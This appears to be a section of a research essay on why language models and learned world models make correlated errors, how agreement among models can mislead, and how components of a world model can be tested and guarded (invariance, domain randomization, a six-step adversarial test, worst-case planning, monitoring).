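If two language models both miss a question with three wrong options, and each picks a wrong option at random, they will pick the same one a third of the time. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined 71 models on Helm, a public leaderboard, and found that when two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong option 60% of the time on average. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and usually nine wrong options, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choices.

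Models from the same company were more alike, but so were more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. Their measure corrects for the fact that accurate models agree often simply because both are right. Two unrelated models that are each right 90% of the time on four-option questions would agree on about 81.3% of them. If they actually agree on 90%, that is 8.7 of the 18.7 percentage points possible above chance, which gives a similarity of 0.46. (The full measure also uses the probability that each model assigns to every option.)

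Shared errors limit the accuracy of a majority vote. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but the vote could not identify which one.

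Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, calculated how many independent votes such a panel is worth. Nine models from seven families judged how one sentence relates to another, for example whether it follows or contradicts. The average correlation between their errors was 0.391, so the panel was worth

9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

independent votes. With this correlation, no number of models could be worth more than 1/0.391, or about 2.6. When all nine gave the same answer, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent models of the same accuracy would almost never be wrong together.

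Even the average correlation can be misleading. For example, three models might be tested on four equally common types of question. All three miss the first type, and each also misses a different one of the other three types. Every model is then wrong half the time, and any two are wrong together a quarter of the time, as they would be if their errors were independent. But all three are wrong together on 25% of the questions, while independent models would be on only 12.5%.

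Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found a similar excess of shared errors among 67 models from 21 providers. All of them missed the same 5.2% of a set of maths problems, compared with about 2.3% predicted from the correlations between pairs of models. The size of the excess is uncertain because the result is based on only 17 problems.

### How much agreement is too much?

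*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) objects that claims of excessive agreement depend on how much agreement one would expect from independent models. Suppose a test has equal numbers of easy and hard questions, and two models each get 90% of the easy ones and 50% of the hard ones right, with otherwise unrelated errors. Each model is wrong on 30% of the questions overall, so someone who ignored difficulty would expect both to be wrong on 9% of them, but the true figure is 13%.

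Difficulty may also explain part of the trend among better models. Kim and colleagues point out that some wrong answers are closer to the truth than others, and that accurate models may be more likely to choose them. Two accurate models might therefore give the same wrong answer to a question on which weaker models would guess.

Kohli tried to control for question difficulty by grouping questions by how much 100 human annotators had disagreed about them. On the main set of questions, this explained only 7% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and the accuracy of independent models, or 14% with finer groups. But questions that are easy for people can be hard for language models, so human disagreement is an imperfect measure of difficulty for models.

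Models on a panel may fail together because of their training or because the question is hard. Either way, someone using the panel can't rely on their agreement. More varied training should help when the training is the cause, but may not help when the question is hard.

### Shared truth or shared error?

As neural networks grow larger and learn more tasks, their representations become more alike. In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed that this happens because the networks are all modeling the same world. If they are right, growing similarity could be a sign that the networks' models of the world are improving.

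A shared picture of reality could plausibly explain why networks agree on right answers, but it does not explain why they choose the same wrong option. A mistake in the answer key may be an exception, since models that agree on the right answer would then appear to share an error. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) reports a question that all 37 models tested got wrong with the same answer, and it would be sensible to check the key first in such a case.

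Networks can also converge without being accurate. Eaton, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Model Agreement via Anchoring*, prove this for several common training methods. One of them, called *stacking*, trains many models and learns how best to weight their predictions. Suppose two teams each stack k models, with no contact between them. If R(k) is the average squared error with k models, the average squared difference between the teams' predictions is at most

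4 × (R(k) − R(2k))

Suppose two teams each average the predictions of 10 models, and doubling the number of models to 20 reduces the squared error only from 0.250 to 0.249. The average squared difference between the teams' predictions is then at most 0.004, so they typically differ by about 0.06 or less, even though they typically miss the truth by 0.5. The teams agree because adding models has almost stopped reducing the error, which can happen while the predictions are still poor. This holds even if the teams collect separate data, as long as the data come from the same source.

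We can't tell from the networks' predictions alone whether they share an error, as was also true of the five networks that predicted how far a block would slide. Afrin and Shihab prove this for reward models, whose scores stay the same if any amount is added to an answer's true quality and subtracted from every model's error. Detecting a shared error from the scores therefore requires an outside check or a further assumption about the errors.

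An engineer can look for evidence about those assumptions. If networks trained on different kinds of data still agree, their agreement is less likely to come from the data. An engineer can also optimize an input against one network and test it on the others. If a change that shouldn't matter alters all their outputs, the networks share a fragile pattern, as the image classifiers did. If it alters only the first network's output, the networks might still share an error that this search did not find.

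An outside check works only if it doesn't share the error it is meant to catch. A stronger network may be a poor choice, since more capable networks tend to make similar mistakes. Afrin and Shihab compared two reward models from different families, both kept out of their panels to serve as checks. The rank correlation between the two models' scores was 0.42 on maths problems but −0.21 on open-ended questions, so at least one of them was a bad guide on the open-ended questions. Maths problems also have answers that a program can verify exactly, much as a robot can check a prediction by acting on it.

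## Which kinds of component hold up best?

Networks can agree because they share an error, so it would help to know in advance which kinds of claim tend to survive optimization. Four candidates are causal relations that hold when someone intervenes, features a simulation keeps fixed while everything else varies, knowledge an agent needs to be competent, and exactly defined concepts. The features kept fixed in simulation have the best experimental record, because researchers have optimized policies against them and then run those policies on real robots. Exactly defined concepts have stronger guarantees, but it is hard to show that a real system meets their conditions.

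### Relations that hold under intervention

A falling barometer predicts a storm, but pushing the needle down doesn't cause one. In *Making Things Happen* (2003), Woodward describes an *intervention* on one variable as a change that can affect a second variable only through the first. A relation between the two is *invariant* if it still holds under at least some interventions on the first. The relation between the force on a spring and its length is invariant, unlike the one between barometer readings and storms.

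A planner needs invariant relations because it chooses actions for their effects. But these relations hold only within a certain range. If someone pulls a spring too hard, it deforms, and the old relation between force and extension no longer holds. A planner that gets more reward the further it stretches the spring will soon pass that point, so a relation being causal isn't enough to show that it will hold under optimization.

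Economists used to fit equations to past data and use them to compare policies. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), the economist Robert Lucas objected that such equations partly describe how people behaved under the old policy. People will behave differently under a new one, so the fitted relations can break down. Economists call this the *Lucas critique*.

For example, suppose that firms hire more when prices rise faster than people expected, so that the unemployment rate, in percent, is

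unemployment = 5 − 0.5 × (inflation − expected inflation)

For years the central bank aims for 2% inflation and misses slightly in both directions, and everyone expects 2%. An economist who fits a line to the data from these years will find that

unemployment = 6 − 0.5 × inflation

According to this line, 8% inflation would reduce unemployment to 2%. The bank tries it, and it works until people come to expect 8% inflation. Unemployment then returns to 5%. Fitting the line again gives 9 − 0.5 × inflation, and by this new line the bank would need 14% inflation to get unemployment back to 2%. Each round raises inflation by six points but lowers unemployment only temporarily.

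Any number of economists could have fitted the line to the same years and agreed on it. The first equation does still hold after the policy changes, because it includes expectations. Lucas proposed building models from things that policy doesn't change, such as people's preferences and the available technology, but it is hard to be sure what those things are. Arturo Estrella and Jeffrey Fuhrer reported in 2003 that some models with forward-looking expectations were less stable across changes in monetary policy than the older models they were meant to improve on.

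Statisticians have tried to find invariant relations automatically. In 2016, Jonas Peters, Peter Bühlmann and Nicolai Meinshausen proposed a method that uses data from several environments, such as hospitals with different treatment rules. It tests every set of possible causes and accepts those that predict the outcome in the same way in every environment. It reports as causes only the variables that appear in all the accepted sets, so if it accepts {A, B} and {A, C}, it reports only A. This is close to Levins's idea of looking for the intersection of several models, but it adds a statistical guarantee. The guarantee requires that none of the differences between environments act directly on the outcome. If the environments are too similar, the method accepts so many sets that no variable appears in all of them.

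*Invariant risk minimization*, which Martin Arjovsky and colleagues proposed in 2019, applies a similar idea to neural networks. They tested it on the task of telling low digits from high ones in pictures of handwritten digits. A digit's shape gave the correct label 75% of the time. Its colour gave the correct label 90% of the time in one training environment and 80% in the other, but only 10% in the test. An ordinary network relied on colour and scored 17% in the test, while the new method scored 67%.

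Later results were less encouraging. Elan Rosenfeld and colleagues showed that, even in a simple linear setting, the method can fail to discard misleading features unless the environments outnumber them. Ishaan Gulrajani and David Lopez-Paz compared many methods of this kind on seven image datasets, and none beat carefully tuned ordinary training by more than about one percentage point. These experiments used fixed test sets, so they don't show how well a supposedly invariant predictor would do if an optimizer searched for its mistakes.

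### What a simulation keeps fixed

In the 1990s, some roboticists evolved robot controllers by testing many and keeping variations of the best ones. This was slow on real robots. *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope of Noise Hypothesis* (Jakobi, 1997) mentions a small wheeled robot that took 65 hours to evolve the ability to avoid collisions. Simulations were faster, but controllers evolved in them could come to depend on features of the simulation that don't exist in reality.

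Jakobi solved this by dividing the simulation into two parts. The *base set* contains the interactions between robot and environment that the behaviour needs, such as how the wheels respond to the motors. Everything else the simulation needs to run is an *implementation aspect*. The simulation keeps the base set in every trial but randomly varies the implementation aspects. A controller that relies on an implementation aspect succeeds in some trials and fails in others, so evolution favours controllers that rely only on the base set.

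Suppose a designer knows only that a sensor returns a whole number from 0 to 13 when it points in a certain direction. The simulation has to return a specific number, so the designer picks 7. A controller can then recognize that direction by looking for a 7. If this trick earns 100 points per trial and an honest strategy earns 80, the trick wins. If the simulation instead picks a number at random for each trial, the trick works only about one time in 14 and averages about 7 points, so the honest strategy wins.

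This is robustness analysis used as a training method. The base set corresponds to Levins's core assumption and the implementation aspects to the auxiliary assumptions, but evolution selects for policies that keep working rather than results that persist. The important difference from comparing a few finished models is that the search itself discards tricks that work in only some versions of the simulation.

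The base set will be slightly wrong too, so Jakobi also varied it by small amounts, which forces controllers to tolerate errors of about that size. Too much variation can prevent any successful controller from evolving.

In *Running Across the Reality Gap* (1998), Jakobi applied the method to a robot with eight legs and sixteen motors. An accurate simulation would have had to predict what happens when legs collide or the robot's belly drags on the ground. Jakobi left this out because none of it happens when the robot walks well, so the simulation had to match reality only during successful walking.

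Outside that range, Jakobi chose errors that would guide the search toward good walking. In reality, a leg in the air doesn't push the robot at all. In the simulation, every leg contributes to the speed of its side, but it contributes less the higher it is. Suppose that two of the four legs on one side push the robot forward by 0.1 each while the other two swing back by 0.1. If all four are at the same height, they cancel out and that side doesn't move. If the pushing legs count at 0.8 and the swinging legs at 0.2, that side moves forward by

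2 × 0.1 × 0.8 − 2 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.12

The search can increase this speed by lifting the swinging legs higher, which a real robot should also do. The simulation models legs incorrectly, but optimizing against it still produces good walking. In the maze with the false gap, by contrast, the error led the planner into the wall.

Jakobi reported that the evolved controllers transferred perfectly to the real robot. The measure of success was whether the robot visibly did what it had evolved to do, which Jakobi admitted can be somewhat subjective. The method also depends on the designer noticing every implementation aspect. Jakobi called this the hardest part, because many of these aspects are subtle by-products of writing the program. Biologists had the same difficulty noticing the assumptions that early models of group selection shared.

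Roboticists now use a similar method called *domain randomization*. In 2017, Josh Tobin and colleagues trained a network to locate objects using only simulated images with random textures, lighting and camera positions. The images looked unrealistic, but the network located real objects to within about 1.5 centimetres.

OpenAI tested the method under much more optimization pressure in *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation* (2018). They used reinforcement learning to train a robot hand to turn a block to one target position after another, and varied friction, weights, delays and many other properties of the simulation. The table shows the median number of successes in a row, out of a maximum of 50.

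| Training | Tested on | Median successes in a row |
|---|---|---|
| All properties randomized | Simulation | 50 |
| All properties randomized | Real hand | 13 |
| Physical properties such as friction not randomized | Real hand | 2 |
| Nothing randomized | Real hand | 0 |

Randomization clearly made the policy more reliable, but a large gap between simulation and reality remained. A search can exploit an error that every version of the simulation contains. For instance, the simulated fingertips were always rigid, while the real ones were rubber.

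A year later, OpenAI trained a robot hand to solve a Rubik's cube, using a program that widened the range of variation whenever the policy did well. The hand succeeded about 60% of the time with moderately scrambled cubes but only 20% of the time with the hardest ones.

Randomization can also make policies too cautious. In *ASAP*, Tairan He and colleagues (2025) give this as a reason to use real data as well. They recorded a humanoid robot's movements, trained a model to compensate for the differences between simulation and reality, and retrained the policy with that correction. The robot followed difficult movements more accurately than it did with domain randomization. Their method measures some of the simulation's errors, which randomization alone can't do.

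### What competence requires

An agent that does well at enough different tasks must have learned something about how the world works, and several theorems make this precise. They assume that the agent is competent and show what it must know, whereas the robot experiments train a policy against a model.

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, consider agents that have to make good decisions after many different interventions on their environment. Suppose a doctor has to judge whether each patient on a ward is infected, knowing only what share of the patients were exposed to a virus and that the rest were kept free of infection. The best judgement for every patient is "infected" if more than half of the ward is infected, and "healthy" otherwise. If the doctor switches from "healthy" to "infected" when the exposed share reaches 62.5%, the doctor is acting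 as if exposure causes infection 80% of the time, because 0.625 × 0.8 = 0.5.

Richens and Everitt prove that, in almost all environments, enough of these switching points reveal all the causal relations among the variables that affect the agent's success. If the agent's decisions are only nearly optimal, the switching points reveal an approximate causal model, which may omit weak causes. The theorem doesn't cover variables that don't affect the agent's success. It also assumes that the decision doesn't change the environment, which excludes most planning problems, though they expect that the theorem can be extended.

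Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, deal with agents that act over many steps. Their theorem concerns goals with up to n stages, and it requires the agent's chance of achieving each goal to be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. Anyone who can observe the policy's choices can then recover the probability P of any transition, with an error of at most

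√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

The proof uses goals that are like bets. Suppose a robot crosses a slippery patch successfully 70% of the time. At the start, it has to commit to succeeding either at most k times in 100 attempts or more than k times. A good agent chooses "more than k" when k is well below 70 and "at most k" when k is well above it, so we can estimate the 70% success rate from the value of k at which it switches.

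For goals with up to 101 stages and δ = 0.1, the formula limits the error for a transition with a probability of 0.5 to about 0.075. For a transition with a probability of 0.001, the limit is about 0.005, nearly five times the probability. An agent can therefore meet the requirement while treating a one-in-a-thousand accident as impossible. An agent whose goals depend only on the immediate result of its next action doesn't need a model of transitions.

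In the maze, every transition has a probability of 0 or 1, so the formula gives an error of zero. An agent that believed in the false gap would bet wrongly on a goal that depends on it and fail that goal every time. The theorem therefore rules out the false gap, but only by assuming that the agent succeeds at such goals. Checking this assumption would take far more work than checking the model. Each of the 400 combinations of a cell and an action could lead to any of 100 cells, and the proof uses about n goals for each of these 40,000 possibilities. An engineer could check the model by trying each of the 400 combinations once.

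Richens and colleagues also tested their method on simulated agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. All the agents failed completely at some goals, which broke the theorem's assumption. The average error in the recovered model still fell as the agents learned to handle longer goals, roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the goal length. This is encouraging if the aim is to find out what an agent knows on average, but a planner can still exploit the remaining errors.

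Two papers extended the theorem in 2026. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) covers agents that act partly at random or can't see the full state, and requires competence at fewer goals. Randomness weakens the guarantee. With goals of 101 stages, δ = 0.1 and a transition probability of 0.5, the limit on the error rises from 0.075 to about 0.12.

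*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) requires the agent to do well only on average over a set of tests. This is more realistic but gives less protection against optimization. The false gap makes two of the 40,000 probabilities in the maze wrong, one for reaching the third cell and one for staying in the second. The average error is only 0.00005, but a planner would still go straight for the gap.

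Nayebi's proof also shows why some distinctions matter more than others. Suppose an agent bets on whether an event with a probability of 0.8 will happen. If it picks the less likely side 10% of the time, its chance of winning falls from 80% to 74%. If the probability is 0.52, even picking the less likely side every time only reduces its chance from 52% to 48%. Good average performance therefore requires an agent to get the clear cases right, but is little evidence that it gets the close ones right.

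The theorems cover only distinctions that the tasks test. Nayebi writes that no theorem can show that an agent must make distinctions that are "never tested by the goals". This fits the failure with the block on the slippery floor, since friction never varied in training.

Nayebi also proves that if two agents do almost perfectly on the same tests and remember only what the tests require, they must distinguish between past events in the same way. This is one good reason to expect competent networks to agree, but only about what the tests required. A policy optimized for a new goal may depend on something else.

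### Concepts meant to withstand any search

The AI alignment researcher John Wentworth has argued that some mathematical definitions can withstand any amount of optimization. He calls them *true names* in *Why Agent Foundations?*, a post about the theory of agents.

The main example is an electronic device that might leak secrets by radio. Requiring zero correlation between the radio signal and the secret isn't enough to prevent leaks. Suppose the secret is −1, 0 or 1, with equal probability, and the signal is its square. The correlation is zero, but anyone who detects a signal of 0 knows the secret. A better requirement is zero *mutual information*, which means that observing the signal doesn't change the probabilities of the possible secrets. Then even the cleverest attacker can't learn anything about the secret from the signal alone.

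Wentworth's test for a true name is to show, by both proof and experiment, that systems satisfying the definition also have the other properties we expect of the concept. This is close to Weisberg's standard for a robust theorem, which also requires evidence that the theorem's condition holds in the real system.

One objection from readers of the post was that an engineer can't confirm zero mutual information from a finite number of measurements, and that a physical device would almost never achieve exactly zero. Wentworth replied that approximations are fine if they hold everywhere. If a model's score for every plan is within 0.1 of the plan's true value, the plan with the highest score is at most 0.2 worse than the best plan, however many plans the search considers. An approximation is dangerous when it is good in one region and bad in another. This is right, but measurements in familiar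 situations can't show that an approximation is good everywhere.

Another objection is that the definition may be applied to too few variables. Suppose the device combines a one-bit secret with a random bit and sends a radio signal of 0 if the bits match and 1 if they differ. The signal alone reveals nothing about the secret. But if the device's electricity use reveals the random bit, an attacker who measures both can work out the secret. The theorem about mutual information is still true, but the engineer applied it to only one of the two leaks. A planner could similarly exploit a variable that a world model leaves out, even if the model defines every concept perfectly.

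Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, ask when two models must contain the same concept. A *latent* is a variable that a model uses to explain its observations. Suppose that two cameras view a door from opposite sides, and that two world models make the same predictions about the pair of images. Whether the door is open is a *natural latent* if it meets two conditions:

- *Mediation.* Once we know whether the door is open, one image tells us nothing more about the other.
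- *Redundancy.* Each image alone is enough to tell whether the door is open.

If the first model has a natural latent, anyone who knows the second model's latents can work out the natural latent's value, provided those latents also fully explain how the images are related. This is because each image shows whether the door is open, so the images share this information, and the second model's latents must account for everything the images share.

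Redundancy is also necessary for the guarantee, because the second model could use one of the images as its latent. If that image didn't show whether the door was open, the latent wouldn't determine it.

The theorem also holds approximately. In one example, someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, records which side came up more often, then repeats this with the same coin. Knowing the second batch of flips leaves an average uncertainty of only 0.058 bits about the majority in the first, compared with 1 bit for a fair coin flip. The theorem then guarantees that the coin's bias determines the majority to within about 0.12 bits.

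This could help engineers find the core that different world models share, which is one of the criteria for a robust claim. But natural latents don't always exist. If the images of the door also share the room's changing light, the door's state no longer explains everything they have in common. Two models can also share a natural latent and both be wrong about the world, because the theorem requires only that their predictions match each other. Wentworth and Lorell give proofs and examples, but no experiments on trained networks.

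Optimization can also break the conditions that a component depends on. One of Wentworth and Lorell's examples is the temperature of a gas in a closed container. Once the gas has settled, every part has the same temperature, so measuring one part is enough. But if a planner heats one end of the container, the parts will have different temperatures, and a model that uses a single number will be wrong.

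## How could a component be tested before it is relied on?

A component of a kind that usually holds up can still fail in a particular model, so an engineer needs a way to test individual claims. Philosophers have recently adapted the idea of robustness to machine learning, mostly for classifiers, and their definitions provide part of such a test.

### What philosophers ask of a robust network

Freiesleben and Grote (2023), in *Beyond generalization*, define robustness as a relation between a *target*, which should stay stable, and a *modifier*, which someone changes. The target T is robust if no change to the modifier M within a stated *domain* moves T by more than a stated *tolerance* α. For every m in the domain,

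distance between T and (T after setting M to m) ≤ α

For example, the target could be the accuracy of a network that detects COVID-19 in X-ray images, and the modifier could be the X-ray machine. The domain would be a list of machines, and the tolerance might be two percentage points.

Freiesleben and Grote point out that engineers usually test one model on many kinds of data, instead of comparing several independent models as Levins did. Engineers who have several models typically merge them to gain accuracy and don't study what the models have in common.

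The definition doesn't specify who chooses the changes. Freiesleben and Grote discuss attackers who alter a network's inputs, and loan applicants who make small transactions to raise their credit scores. In both cases, someone outside the system looks for its weaknesses, whereas with a world model the agent's own planner does this. The definition can cover a planner if the modifier is the policy and the domain is every policy the planner could choose. But the condition has to hold for every policy in the domain, including the worst, so testing a sample of typical policies can't establish it.

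Hornischer (2025) proves in *Robustness and trustworthiness in AI* that one natural demand for robustness is too strong. Suppose a world model predicts whether a push will tip over a box, and we trust it only if each prediction stays the same when the push changes by less than 1 newton. If the model predicts that 5 newtons won't tip the box, it must predict the same for 5.9 newtons, then for 6.8, and so on, so a model that met this demand would make the same prediction for every push.

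A more general theorem doesn't require inputs to change gradually. It shows that four plausible principles, including that trustworthy behaviour is robust, together imply that trustworthy behaviour can have no boundary between similar cases.

Hornischer also considers weaker requirements. One lets the margin shrink to any size near a boundary, but standard classifiers then count as robust however they were trained. A more promising one requires only that most similar inputs, say 70%, lead to the same behaviour. This is still weak protection against a planner, which searches for the exceptions. Even if only 1% of the plans similar to a given plan are exceptions, a search through 100 similar plans will include at least one exception 63% of the time.

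In practice, the theorem is a reason to leave a gap in a component's stated scope. An engineer could claim that the box stays up below 20 newtons and tips above 25, and nothing about the forces in between. No chain of small changes then connects the two ranges, so both claims can be robust.

Schuster and Boge (2025), in *How can we trust opaque systems?*, set criteria for explanations of what a network does, such as the commonly used *saliency map*, which highlights the pixels that influenced a prediction. Different methods should give the same explanation of the same network and different explanations of different networks. Each method should also explain similar cases similarly and different cases differently.

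It is easy to forget to check whether an explanation changes when the network does. Researchers found that many saliency maps look very similar for a trained network and for one with random weights, so those maps can't be showing what the trained network learned. Schuster and Boge accept that explanations can be consistent and still wrong, but their criteria don't include a search for inputs on which all the methods fail together.

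### A test in six steps

We propose a test that combines the philosophers' criteria with adversarial testing, which means searching for ways to make a system fail. Nobody has tried the combined test on a trained world model.

1. *State the component and its scope.* The scope says which states and actions the claim covers, for how many steps, and how large an error is acceptable.
2. *List what the models share.* This includes their design, training data and sensors, and any assumptions built into all of them.
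3. *Vary the shared things too.* Build at least one model without each item on the list, and see whether its prediction changes.
4. *Check that the inputs could reveal a failure.* If the claim were false, the models would need to receive some sign of it and respond to that sign.
5. *Search for the policy under which the component fails worst.* The search should be at least as strong as the planner that will later use the model.
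6. *Compare predictions with what happens.* Run the policies from step 5 in reality and record every result that differs from the prediction.

The first three steps come from robustness analysis. Step 4 extends the check that Khan and Šiljak suggest making before relying on an ensemble's disagreement. Step 5 is adversarial testing, and step 6 is ordinary observation, which both Levins and his critics considered necessary.

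### Two claims about the maze

In the earlier maze with 400 possible steps, the models wrongly predict that the agent can step east from the second cell of the top row. We will add some invented details to work through the test. Walls block 180 of the steps. The wall at the false gap is a pane of glass, which doesn't show up in images from the camera above the maze. Five networks, all trained on the same recordings, predict the agent's next cell from its position and the camera image.

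In one recording, an agent bumped into the glass from the east, so the networks correctly predict that stepping west through it fails. No agent tried to step east through it, and all five networks give that step about a 97% chance of success.

The engineer tests two components. "Walls are solid" means that an agent stays where it is if it steps into a visible wall. "This gap is open" means that a step east from the second cell leads to the third.

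In *Step 1*, the engineer gives "walls are solid" a scope of 178 steps, since the glass accounts for the other two, and limits it to 20 pushes in a row, because a wall might eventually give way. "This gap is open" covers a single step. Stating the scope makes clear that "walls are solid" doesn't cover places where the camera shows no wall, though it doesn't expose the error.

*Step 2* produces a list that includes the networks' design, the recordings and the camera. The networks also treat the two directions through a passage as separate facts, which is easier to overlook.

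In *step 3*, the engineer trains five more networks from new random starting points, and they all predict the gap. Hornischer suggests this kind of retraining as a way to apply robustness analysis to machine learning, but here it doesn't reveal the error. The engineer then writes a simulator that stores each wall once for both directions. Because a bump from the east was recorded, the simulator blocks the step east as well. Its prediction differs from the networks', which exposes the error.

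This works only because of that one bump, and only if the engineer thinks to write such a simulator. Without the bump, the simulator would have the same gap, and the engineer would need new recordings. If the new recordings covered 100 of the 400 steps, chosen at random, there would be a one-in-four chance that they included the right one.

Suppose the engineer didn't write the simulator. In *step 4*, the engineer edits visible walls out of the camera image, and the networks change their predictions from blocked to open, which shows that they respond to visible walls. The engineer then photographs the maze with and without a spare pane of glass, and a classifier can't tell the photographs apart. So the networks' agreement that the gap is open isn't evidence that it is free of glass.

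The same doubt applies to every step that looks open. The networks predict that 221 steps are open, and the recordings show agents completing 200 of them. Step 4 therefore leaves 21 steps to check, including the false gap, but doesn't identify which one is the error.

In *step 5*, the engineer searches for the plan that would lose the most if one of those 21 steps failed. For a goal in the top row, that plan is the shortcut, and its predicted return would fall from about 0.81 to zero. For "walls are solid", the search produces policies that push at walls in unusual ways, such as 20 times in a row.

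In *step 6*, the agent tries the shortcut and hits the glass on its second step, which proves that "this gap is open" is false. Finding the error by trying all 400 steps in random order would have taken about 200 trials on average, and trying only the 21 would have taken 11. "Walls are solid" passes if no visible wall gives way under any of the policies the search proposed.

A new goal could make one of the other 20 steps important, so the engineer would have to repeat steps 5 and 6 for each new goal.

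### What a pass allows

Passing a test supports relying on a component within the test's scope, as long as the planner doesn't search harder than the test did. Suppose one policy in 10,000 makes a wall give way. A test of 2,000 random policies would miss all of them 82% of the time. A planner that compares 100,000 policies would almost certainly have at least one among its candidates, and would choose it if the model predicted a broken wall and a shorter route.

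A directed search should find failures faster than random sampling, but it is hard to say how much faster without knowing what the failures look like. Whether a component passes also depends on the list in step 2. If the engineer leaves out something all the models share, the test may not vary it and the search may not look for the failures it causes.

### Other safeguards

Engineers can also guard against errors without testing each component. This table compares the test with three alternatives when every network in an ensemble has the false gap.

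| Safeguard | What happens at the gap | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Six-step test | The agent finds the glass before anyone relies on the model | Extra models and real trials |
| Worst-case planning | The agent takes the shortcut | Computing time and overcaution |
| Monitoring | The agent hits the glass once, then changes its plan | The first failure |
| Limiting the search | It depends on the limit | Good plans that the agent can't use |

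**Worst-case planning** means choosing the plan whose lowest score across a set of models is highest. In the maze, all five networks share the gap, so the planner still chooses the shortcut. If the engineer adds the simulator from step 3, the shortcut's lowest score falls to zero and the planner chooses the detour. The method therefore works only if at least one model lacks the error. If the models also disagree about many harmless things, the planner may avoid good routes.

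The set can also consist of one model plus a range of possible errors. Nath, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026), in *Pixels to Proofs*, find this range with *conformal prediction*, which uses errors on held-out data to set a limit for future errors. For all the errors in a 10-step plan to stay within their limits 90% of the time, it is enough for the error at each step to do so 99% of the time. With 999 held-out errors, the limit for each step is the 990th smallest. With fewer than 99, the method can't set a finite limit. The planner then looks for a plan that is safe for every error within the limits.

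Nath and colleagues tested this on simulated robots that had to obey safety constraints. When an arm had to carry a cube without lifting its gripper above 9 centimetres, the planner with error margins obeyed the constraint in 94% of trials, compared with 31% for a similar planner without them. When two arms moved a rope around an obstacle, the rates were 100% and 69%, though the planner with margins reached the goal slightly less often. The margins added less than 10% to the planning time.

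These guarantees assume that errors during use and held-out errors come from the same source in random order. A planner can break this assumption by choosing unusual actions. Nath and colleagues reduce the risk by keeping the planner within familiar states and collecting held-out data from varied starting points and goals. These measures wouldn't help in the maze, because both cells beside the glass are familiar. The held-out recordings contain no step east into the glass, so the planner wouldn't allow for an error there.

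**Monitoring** compares each prediction with what the robot observes next. Cao and Bansal use the size of recent errors to set a margin around the next prediction. If any state within that margin looks too dangerous, a safety policy takes over.

The margin adjusts after each prediction. A fraction 1 − a of past errors fall below it, where a starts at 0.2. When an error falls outside the margin (a miss), a drops by 0.04 and the margin tends to widen. When an error falls inside (a hit), a rises by 0.01 and the margin tends to narrow. One miss therefore balances four hits, so in the long run about one error in five is a miss. However the world changes, the share of misses over T steps can differ from 20% by at most 17/T, so it can't exceed 37% after 100 steps or 21.7% after 1,000.

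Cao and Bansal also put an upper limit on the margin so that the filter doesn't react to impossible states, which weakens the guarantee. With their settings for a simulated arm, up to 47% of errors could fall outside the margin over 100 steps, and even that holds with only 95% probability. The guarantee also requires the new run to resemble the runs used to set the limit, which may not be true once the safety policy takes over. It limits how often errors exceed the margin but doesn't limit how often the robot fails.

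The experiments are more encouraging than the guarantee. When the tomato-throwing robot arm had out-of-date camera images, their method rescued about twice as many failing throws as the best alternative, but it took about 40 milliseconds per step, compared with 17 or 18 for the others. Khan and Šiljak also found that observed error was much more sensitive than disagreement. After a sudden shove to the block, an alarm based on observed error went off in 85% of rollouts, compared with 6% for one based on disagreement. Both went off in about 5% of ordinary rollouts.

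Monitoring can catch an error that every model shares, but only after it has affected a real step. In the maze, the agent can recover. After it hits the glass, it marks the step as blocked, goes back and takes the detour, for a total of at most 10 steps instead of 7. If there were a stairwell behind the false gap instead of a pane of glass, the agent would already have fallen by the time monitoring caught the error.

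**Limiting the search** can mean comparing fewer plans, looking fewer steps ahead or using only part of the model. Comparing fewer plans can exclude good plans along with bad ones. Drawing ten random three-step plans would usually avoid the false shortcut, but a particular seven-step detour comes up on average once in 16,384 random seven-step plans. Looking fewer steps ahead doesn't help here either, because the shortcut is shorter than the detour.

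Frauenknecht and colleagues prefer to restrict the planner to the part of the model where predictions are good. Their method trains a second policy to replace actions that would lead to failure or to uncertain states. The permitted region grows as the robot collects data. The method reduced failures about a hundredfold compared with methods that only limit the average number of failures, though without a strict guarantee.

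Their methods identify the good part of the model by low disagreement, so they would permit the false gap. The engineer could instead permit only the 200 open steps that agents have completed in the recordings. This would rule out the false gap without any new trials, but it would also rule out 20 steps that really are open. A robot with continuous movements never repeats a step exactly, so its engineer would have to decide which new situations are similar enough to recorded ones. Khan and Šiljak point out that measures that compare camera images can't detect differences in friction, because a slippery floor can look the same as any other.
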